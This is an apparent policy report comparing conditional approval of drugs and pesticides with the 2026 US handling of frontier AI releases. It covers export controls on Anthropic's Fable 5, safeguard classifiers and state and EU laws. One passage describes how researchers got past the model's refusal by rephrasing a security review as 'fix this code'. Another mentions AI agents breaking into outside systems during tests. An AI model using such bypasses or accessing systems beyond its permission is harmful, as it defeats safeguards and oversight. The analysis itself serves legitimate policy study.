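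Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined whether cancer drugs eventually showed the benefit that the early measure had predicted. They counted each use of a drug separately, because one drug can treat several cancers, and found 46 uses that had had at least five years for their trials. Of these, 15 per cent still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years, according to the American Association for Cancer Research article *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed a larger group over a longer period.

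| Count | Approvals covered | Trials completed or approval made regular | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG | 278 applications for all diseases, 1992–2021 | 50% | 13% | 37% |
| Liu and colleagues | 46 cancer uses with at least five years of follow-up | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 cancer uses, 1992–2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% |

About one in five cancer drug approvals has ended in withdrawal, so withdrawal is a real possibility, at least for these drugs. But these figures don't show how many failed trials led to a withdrawal, so they don't give the probability that regulators respond.

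A company can meet the condition of its approval without showing that its drug helps patients live longer or better. The ASCO Post's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Demonstrated Benefit Within 5 Years* reports that drugs had been shown to extend survival or improve quality of life in only 43 per cent of the 46 uses. At least a fifth of the 46 had therefore gained regular approval without such evidence. Even the 43 per cent may be too high, because Liu and colleagues relied on published results, as OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* points out. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that in more than half of accelerated approvals, the confirmatory trial also relied on an indirect measure.

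AACR also reports that between 2013 and 2017 the time to withdraw a drug that lacked benefit fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. Part of this fall is probably an artefact, because the slowest withdrawals from the later years were missing from the data. A drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to be withdrawn by 2024, when Liu and colleagues published. Over the same period, the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. This rise is harder to attribute to missing slow cases, since they would have lowered the figure.

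### Makena, 2011 to 2023

Makena was a synthetic hormone for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women* describes a trial, published in 2003, in which 36.3 per cent of women who took the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9 per cent of those who took a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit seemed clear. In 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval, treating fewer early births as a sign that babies would be healthier, and required a confirmatory trial.

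That trial was nearly four times as large as the first. According to the FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information*, the babies were no healthier, and the drug did not reduce early births. The agency found that differences between the women in the two trials did not explain the conflicting results.

In 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing its approval of Makena. The company, Covis Pharma, asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. In March 2023 Covis announced that it had withdrawn the drug voluntarily, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *FDA officially withdraws approval of Makena*. On 6 April the FDA commissioner and chief scientist withdrew the approval with immediate effect. That was two and a half years after the proposal (Craven 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*), or about a fifth of the drug's time on the market.

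The 2011 approval of Makena had reasonable support from a placebo-controlled trial that found a large effect. The FDA later had a clear result against the drug and the legal power to act on it, but still took years to withdraw it. Makena had known risks, and the agency concluded that without proof of benefit "no level of risk is justified". Some use remained possible after the withdrawal, because doctors could use up supplies they already had, and US law still allows pharmacies to mix products with the same ingredient under certain conditions.

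### Pesticide studies that nobody chased

US pesticide law allows conditional registration, in which the EPA lets a company sell a product with some required data missing. The EPA can do this if the product closely resembles one already on sale, or if the company is adding a use to an existing product. It can also register a new active ingredient if the company has not had time to produce newly required data, but it must find that use in the meantime will not cause unreasonable harm and is in the public interest. Companies typically get one to four years to supply the data.

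The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Pesticides* (2013) that the EPA did not know how many conditional registrations it had. The EPA's database listed 11,205 of 16,156 active registrations as conditional, but staff had misused the category, and the software did not let them change a product's status after a company had sent its data. The agency also had no reliable way to tell which studies were overdue. Each of its 20 product managers oversaw about 800 registrations using spreadsheets, handwritten notes and memory.

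The EPA registered the weedkiller foramsulfuron in November 2002 and asked for two studies of its effects on plants by December 2004. In 2012, during a routine review, officials discovered that the company had never submitted them. The company registering the insecticide acetamiprid submitted a honeybee study in 2001, before the EPA granted the registration. In another routine review in 2012, officials discovered that the agency had never evaluated it.

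The EPA had already faced criticism over pesticides and bees. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had chosen clothianidin, an insecticide from the same family as acetamiprid, as one of two case studies of products it thought the EPA had improperly allowed onto the market, according to its *Yes, EPA Pesticide Loophole is a Mess*. Pesticide Action Network, another advocacy group, and beekeepers sued the agency over conditional registrations of pesticides that harm bees.

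EPA officials told GAO that the extra data had sometimes led them to make minor changes to a registration, but they could not recall it leading to any cancellations. One explanation is that the products were safe. The agency had to judge each one against a safety standard before registering it, and four of the five industry respondents to GAO's survey thought that missing data posed little risk to the public. *Environmental advocates target possible flaws in EPA pesticide system* (2013) reports that the EPA also said its own review showed that poor record-keeping had not affected safety. The other explanation is that the agency rarely checked its files, and officials could not cancel a registration because of a study, such as one on bees, that they didn't know they had.

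The EPA checked 544 conditional registrations from 2004 to 2010 and concluded that companies had completed 96 per cent of the required actions on time. GAO could not verify this, partly because the EPA could not find some of the supporting documents. If the figure is right, companies usually do what they promise. But it doesn't measure whether officials read what companies send, which the acetamiprid case shows is also necessary.

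### An agreement to cancel

Three years after the EPA officials gave their recollection, Bayer's insecticide flubendiamide became the exception to it. When the EPA granted the conditional registration, Bayer agreed to cancel the product voluntarily if the required data were unfavorable. The EPA later decided that they were, but Bayer refused to cancel it.

The EPA moved to cancel the registration, and in 2016 an administrative judge, Biro, upheld the cancellation. According to Agri-Pulse's *EPA judge upholds pesticide registration cancellation*, she said the EPA "took a leap of faith" in approving the product and could have refused because it already had data suggesting environmental risk. Bayer complained that she had excluded discussion of the scientific issues.

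That exclusion probably explains why the agreement was so useful to the EPA. The hearing was mainly about whether Bayer had broken a promise, when it might otherwise have become a long argument about what the studies showed. An advance agreement is fairer when it states the threshold precisely, because the company may get no second chance to argue about the evidence. Even with the agreement, the EPA had to win a case against Bayer before the product lost its registration, and one victory doesn't show how often such clauses succeed.

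### Why a bad result gets a slow response

Once a product is on sale, people come to depend on it. Makena and its generic copies were the only approved treatments for their purpose, so withdrawing them left doctors with no approved alternative.

The company has come to depend on the product too. Justice Douglas worried about money already spent on a reactor, and a drug company also has income to protect. HHS OIG estimated that the US public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue trials, or about $250 million per drug per year. That is spending rather than profit, and some of the drugs may well work, but it shows roughly what another year without a bad result can be worth to a company. A fine of $1 million would hardly matter by comparison. HCPLive quotes researchers who studied late trials as saying that manufacturers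 "face few consequences for delays".

The company that would suffer from a bad result usually runs the study, recruits the patients and has much control over the pace. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs took a median of 2.2 years to reach regular approval if the confirmatory trial showed longer survival, and 3.7 years if it didn't. Companies may hurry the trials they expect to succeed. But trials of effective drugs can also produce clear results sooner, as seemed to happen in 2003, when researchers stopped Makena's first trial early. Under either explanation, a late trial is a sign that the result may be bad.

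After approval, as in the Taranaki case, officials also need a reason to intervene. The agency has to build a case, offer a hearing and defend its decision. With Makena, the FDA had to prove only that nobody had shown the drug worked, not that it had injured anyone. The work of starting and finishing the case shifted to the agency and took two and a half years. This suggests a narrower change than the shift in the burden of proof that critics often describe.

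### What made a response more likely

The best-supported improvement is to have the confirmatory trial running before approval. In the study by Tibau and colleagues, cancer uses whose trials were already under way reached regular approval in a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the rest. Including withdrawn drugs barely changed the gap. Part of the gap may arise because companies start trials early for their most promising drugs. Still, there is reason to expect an effect, because a trial that has already enrolled patients can't be delayed for years before it starts. Also, once a drug is approved, patients who can get it from a doctor have less reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo.

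In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards. The law also requires companies to report progress every six months and clarifies the withdrawal procedure. An FDA spokesperson said the agency could now withdraw drugs more quickly where appropriate (Medical Xpress, 2024).

The law lets the agency decide when to use its new power, so the reform's effect depends partly on the officials whose slowness prompted it. The study by Tibau and colleagues covers approvals only up to 2022, which is too early to test the reform. Drugs usually waited about three years for regular approval, so not many of those approved under the new rules would be expected to have an outcome before 2026.

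A simple before-and-after comparison could give the reform too much credit, because public attention may have raised the response rate without any new power. RAPS reports that 18 of the 35 applications withdrawn since 1992 were withdrawn after the start of January 2021 but before Congress changed the law. The FDA's 2021 approval of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, had raised concerns about the whole pathway and prompted the inspector general's investigation.

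For pesticides, much of the improvement came from routine administrative changes. In 2010, EPA managers began meeting at least quarterly to question whether each proposed conditional registration of a new active ingredient was justified, and the number of these registrations fell. GAO first pointed out in 1986 that the EPA had no system for monitoring whether companies submitted the data required for conditional registrations. According to GAO, the agency had an automated tracking system by June 2024, 38 years later. Tracking ensures that someone notices a missing study, but it doesn't guarantee that the EPA will act on it.

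By then the EPA had also stopped using conditional registration for new active ingredients, while keeping it for new uses and new products. This avoids late responses by making the decision earlier, when the agency's position is strongest. The FDA's experience gives some support for using that position. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* examined 24 drugs and reported concerns about three. The FDA had approved all three despite doubts among its own reviewers or advisers. Two are now off the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is late.

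In the pesticide and drug cases, missing a deadline did not stop sales. The law lets the EPA register a new active ingredient only for as long as it takes to produce the data, yet foramsulfuron stayed on sale for years after its studies were due. Under the redrafted AI permit, a late result counts as a failure. A clause like that would have restricted foramsulfuron in December 2004, without any official having to remember the deadline. It would also have penalised companies whose trials were late for good reasons, so a regulator would need a way to grant extensions before the deadline passes.

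### What patients gained in the meantime

Accelerated approval exists because people can die waiting for full proof. Naci and colleagues estimated how early access to cancer drugs affected people on Medicare, which insures Americans aged 65 and over. About 179,000 of them received drugs for 90 uses that the FDA approved this way between 2012 and 2020. About 80 per cent got drugs for uses that later gained regular approval, and 17 per cent got them for uses that companies or the FDA later withdrew. Compared with waiting for regular approval, early access added an estimated 76,164 years of life.

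That averages about five months per patient, but three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68 per cent of the gain. More than half of the patients received drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit. The extra cost to Medicare averaged about $263,000 per year of life gained, and ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

A regulator can't know in advance which three approvals will matter most, so the many disappointing drugs are partly a result of approving the good ones early. This is a strong argument for conditional approval of drugs for deadly diseases, but it doesn't excuse late trials, because the patients who benefited didn't need the failed drugs to stay on sale longer.

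The argument for early release is weaker for most AI models than for cancer drugs. Someone with advanced lung cancer may have few alternatives and bears most of the drug's risk. An AI company's customers can usually keep using last year's model for a few more months, and a new model may endanger people who aren't customers. The argument would be stronger for a model that finds a treatment or protects a hospital's computers.

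Stricter conditions can also harm patients by delaying treatment. If the FDA had delayed all of these approvals by six months so that companies could start their trials, patients might have lost about a sixth of the gain, or 12,700 years of life. This assumes that early access lasts three years and that patients start treatment at a steady rate. The true loss would probably have been much smaller, because most companies had already started their trials before approval, which the new law lets the FDA require. Tibau and colleagues found 102 cancer uses that had gained regular approval, and 81 of these had a confirmatory trial running on the day of accelerated approval.

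## How releases were held back in the United States in 2026

The FDA took two and a half years to withdraw the drug Makena after its own drug centre proposed doing so. In June 2026, by contrast, the US Commerce Department restricted a new AI model about a day after officials heard of a flaw in its safeguards, and the developer took the model offline that night. American officials can evidently respond quickly to bad news about AI, but it is harder to tell what standard they applied and whether the response made anyone safer, partly because the government has published so little.

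### A voluntary 30-day review

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

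The 30 days therefore come before a few selected organisations, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get early access, and public release may come later still. The order does not specify what happens if government testers find something alarming. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On paper, developers can decline the testing, and its results are not binding.

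The draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May allowed 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), and some people in the industry wanted 14. Trump rejected the draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The shorter period matters less for hacking than it would for biology, because evaluators can reuse existing hacking tests. But even 90 days would have been too short to build another test like Zero Energy.

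The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short. It also noted that the order relied on existing budgets. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, described the opposite fear within the industry, that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

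On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, the agencies had finished the framework on time. The tests are voluntary and cover only cyber security. The government had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

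*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House asked the two companies in September not to give their latest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. An unnamed senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the US review delays testing by an institute much better funded than its American counterpart.

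### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

The two sides disagree about whether the government had agreed to the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, administration officials complained that the company had ignored the executive order and had not waited for a planned clearinghouse that could have signed off on the model. That complaint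 is weak because the order was a week old, was voluntary, and gave the clearinghouse no role in approving models. The clearinghouse's job was to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's protections. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which draws on several American outlets, reports that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a source familiar with the company's position said Anthropic suddenly got 90 minutes to comply, and that nobody had told it of a national security threat beforehand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the bypass was narrow.

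The two sides did not reach an agreement, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 14 June a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The same day, more than 80 cyber security executives and experts published a letter asking the government to lift the controls. Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department on 15 June to negotiate, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, joined them.

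Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic from the licence requirement, but it left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

The Commerce Department had never used its powers this way. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown explains that the first letter relied on two provisions. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But most customers use an AI model remotely,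 and the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Most public information about the technical settlement comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company trained a new classifier to recognise the technique Amazon had reported. The classifier is a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's output, and Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

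This condition offers narrow protection. The figure applies to a single technique, and at a block rate of exactly 99 per cent, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also wrongly flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

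When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 and write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If those tests are right, the classifier prevented very little harm.

The study conditions concern future models. Anthropic promised government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials can test both before broad release. It will also assign technical staff to help the testers and supply computing power.

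Lutnick stated the terms more loosely in his letter of 30 June. Reuters saw the letter, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises it. The table sorts the main terms from both accounts.

| Term | Kind of condition | Stated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Block the technique in Amazon's report | Protective | None published; Anthropic reports over 99% |
| Find and address security risks | Partly study, partly protective | None |
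| Give officials early access to future models and safeguards | Study | None |
| Cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models | Depends on the protocols | None |
| Report malicious activity to the government | Study (monitoring) | None |

Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. This power gives the promises some force, as the reopening clause does in the redrafted permit. But "circumstances" could mean almost anything, and neither account specifies what test result would keep a future model off the market. Anthropic also agreed to cooperate on protocols that nobody had yet written, a problem similar to the one before the California court that struck down the studies in Gualala.

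### Uncharacterised, or only disputed?

The security specialist Katie Moussouris was apparently the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she said the researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5 to review the code for security issues, and it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it did, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thought this should never have led to export controls.

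Anthropic agrees that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, although it has an interest in that conclusion. Its comparison with other models is stronger evidence. It reports that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Outside specialists can check that claim, and the open letter made a similar one.

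On Stirling's grid, the dispute over the Amazon finding was mostly a case of ambiguity. Everyone could find out what the model had done, but people disagreed about whether repairing faulty code and writing scripts to test the repairs counted as a dangerous ability. Longer study of Fable 5 would not have settled that disagreement. The useful question was how much more an attacker could do with Fable 5 than with models already on sale, and evaluators could have answered it in days by giving those models the same tasks.

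But officials had some reason to worry about more than this one technique. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards kept the public from using the same model for that purpose. Nobody knew on 12 June whether a broader bypass would follow. It is reassuring that by 30 June no tester had found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but the search was still going on.

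Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the technique, according to a report by the news site Semafor cited in Financial Express. Semafor could not establish how they had reached that view, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. Reuters reported that Lutnick's letter mentioned possible diversion to foreign military intelligence, while Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two accounts are compatible if the letter named the danger that the law requires but offered no evidence of it. The risk of foreign use may really have been uncertain, but outsiders cannot tell.

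A suspension of a few days would have been easy to defend on this evidence. Mowshowitz ridicules the finding but still thinks that the White House needs the power to have a model taken offline and that Anthropic should have complied when officials asked. The remaining two weeks are harder to justify, because the argument that other models could do the same work was public by 14 June. The controls stayed in place for another 16 days, during which companies were without a tool they could have used to repair their own systems. Anthropic objected that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

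Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating such bypasses. The current proposal measures how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. The scale would at least make the next dispute more specific, but the companies that stand to lose from a high score are writing it.

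### GPT-5.6 and the request from Washington

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limited release after seeing the company's plans and the model's capabilities, and that it had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

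The preview was a staged release, and the order of the stages made sense for hacking risks. Defenders who get a model twelve days before everyone else can look for flaws in their own systems first. Users of Fable 5 had no such advantage, because Anthropic had to switch the model off for both defenders and attackers. Even Mythos 5 took two weeks to return to some of its partners.

It is not known what officials learned in those twelve days. OpenAI attributed the limit to the government's request and did not mention any test result. The salmon farmers in the Marlborough Sounds knew what monitoring results they needed before they could add another 1,000 tonnes of feed. OpenAI may have received similar terms in private, but outsiders could not judge whether GPT-5.6 had met them.

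### Decisions that nobody ordered

Companies also held models back because of their own test results. Anthropic kept its first Mythos model from wide release in April because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI limited work on Astra in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

These decisions show that voluntary testing sometimes changes a release. The response probability for a company acting alone is therefore above zero, but the decisions do not show how high it is. People usually hear about it when a company withholds a model, but managers who see a worrying result and go ahead anyway have little reason to disclose it. As a result, the known cases probably make companies look more cautious than they are.

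Shelving one version of a model does not stop a company from developing the next. By November OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Continuing may be reasonable if OpenAI fixed what was wrong with the earlier version, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has, just as Anthropic alone decided in February to drop its pledge to pause.

### The reviewer

CAISI, now called CAISSI, would be the obvious body to make that decision more independent. Its $10 million budget would pay for 25 evaluators to cover every major American developer, if each evaluator cost $400,000 a year, including computing (an invented figure).

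The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that officials hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since also been acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Even OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

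Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps a larger budget. Both could happen. In terms of the worked example, more money would raise the chance of finding a harm, while political control could lower the chance that anyone hears about it or acts on it.

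The Fable 5 case shows why publication matters. Anthropic reports that researchers at the centre tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This finding carries less weight than a government laboratory's verdict should, because it reached the public through the company being tested, without a description of what the researchers tried. It is also hard to reconcile with the fact that the weakness of the old safeguards had led to the export controls.

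The NSA also reviews models, and it has far greater resources than CAISSI. Under the executive order, the NSA's director decides which models the framework covers. The agency's benchmarks are classified. There are good reasons not to publish a test of how well a model can attack computers, but without seeing the benchmarks, outsiders can't tell whether a review was careful or cursory.

### The accord and its deadlines

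On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that Trump called morally binding. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord keeps the United States on a self-regulatory path. The companies promised to put strong internal controls in place, set up teams to run them, create an independent committee to oversee those teams, and work with independent outside auditors. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start'*). Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

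Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the official White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Asking for these controls is sensible, since several companies' agents broke into outside systems during tests that summer. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim to have" a board committee meet to review compliance.

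The dates improve the accord because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But the quoted terms do not require a company to publish an audit, so outsiders cannot see whether the auditor found anything. Nor do they require a company to show the audit to the government or delay a release after a bad one. Each company sets its own minimum standards and chooses its own auditor, and its board decides how to respond to any problem the auditor finds.

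### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now runs a "de facto licensing" system that is voluntary in name only. It says officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without authority from Congress. It worries that a president could use this power to favour a friendly company or punish a critic. This worry has some grounds, because earlier in 2026 the government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

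The administration describes the same system as cooperation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the executive order explicitly disclaims licensing and that Vance, when the accord was signed, praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. A defender of this view could add that the government made a request to OpenAI and cleared its model within two weeks, and that Anthropic's case began with a specific warning after release. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

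Judged by whether a developer could refuse, the US system in June and July 2026 is more accurately described as licensing than as voluntary. In the best-documented case, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw a model, the company argued, and an order with criminal penalties followed within hours. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a limit it had not wanted. That sequence doesn't prove that OpenAI agreed out of fear of the same treatment, but any company in its position would have considered the possibility.

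There is less evidence for later months. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models on 22 September, and it is unclear whether the US review that officials wanted had finished by then. If it hadn't, the companies needed less permission to launch than the critics suppose.

The company that built Fermi 1 knew what regulators legally had to find before it could run its reactor, and the unions that opposed the reactor could challenge the decision in court. An AI developer, by contrast, faces a classified threshold and an unpublished framework. It has a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials, but much less guidance on which faults to fix before release. Companies may also become less willing to report flaws. After Amazon's researchers reported a modest one, hundreds of millions of people lost access to the model, so the next company to find a flaw in a partner's product may hesitate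 before telling the government.

The critics want the government to keep this power. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president clear, temporary authority to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review, and it considers the FRONTIER Act an early attempt at this. After its newest product had been unavailable for nineteen days, Anthropic also asked for strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer.

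## What AI laws and bills require before release

Anthropic has asked for regulation that binds every frontier developer equally, but left open how strong it should be. Several governments already have rules for the release of AI models, and members of Congress have proposed more. How much protection a rule offers depends largely on five things: whether anyone must evaluate the model, who does it, whether someone must judge the risk acceptable, whether anyone can refuse the release, and what happens if the evaluation is late or missing. Many of the rules set strict requirements for the evaluation but let the developer decide whether to release the model.

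### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. These duties have applied since August 2025. The developer does the evaluation itself and doesn't need anyone's permission to release the model.

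The EU AI Act doesn't define how much risk is too much. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. A company that signs its safety chapter must sort each systemic risk into tiers, usually according to what the model can do, and state which tiers it considers acceptable. It must leave a margin for error in its tests and safeguards. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before releasing the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

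This commits the company to act on a bad result, but the company sets the tiers and decides which one its model is in. The Code adds two checks. Signatories must normally use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They must also send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 working days later, when customers may already be using the model.

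The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

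No fine or order restricting a model appears to have become public in the first months of these powers, though the Commission can ask a company for information without announcing it. A few months is too short to judge the response probability. The design resembles the FDA's position after it approved Makena, because officials have to build a case against a product that people already use. After testing a model, the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if it has a "serious and substantiated concern", which the official in the invented case, with only a vague sense of danger, would not have.

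### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers must explain in the framework how they use these assessments to decide whether to release a model, but the law doesn't set a maximum level of risk. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

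A company can therefore comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it. It can also weaken the framework later, for example by dropping a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause. The company must then publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change.

The law's supporters would answer that it was never meant to decide which models can be released. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad policies by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. The law makes companies disclose evidence that later laws can use. On this account, SB 53 is openly a study condition, and whether it makes anyone safer depends on what legislators do with the evidence. Ziosi et al. say that the law should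 not be the final policy.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed the ban and replaced much of the text with rules modelled on California's. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

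Under the dropped ban, a developer would have judged its own model first, without needing an official's approval, and the state's attorney general could have sued if that judgement was unreasonable. The ban would still have given the company's lawyers and safety staff a legal reason to hold back a model after a bad test result. Under the amended law, they can instead point to the company's framework, which the company can rewrite.

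Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two laws but adds outside audits. An audit could reveal that a company never ran a test it had promised. Audits are less useful when a company's framework requires too little, because an auditor who checks compliance with the company's own rules can give a clean report even if those rules are weak.

### A federal test with no pass mark

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, sounds much stricter. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that didn't take part could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

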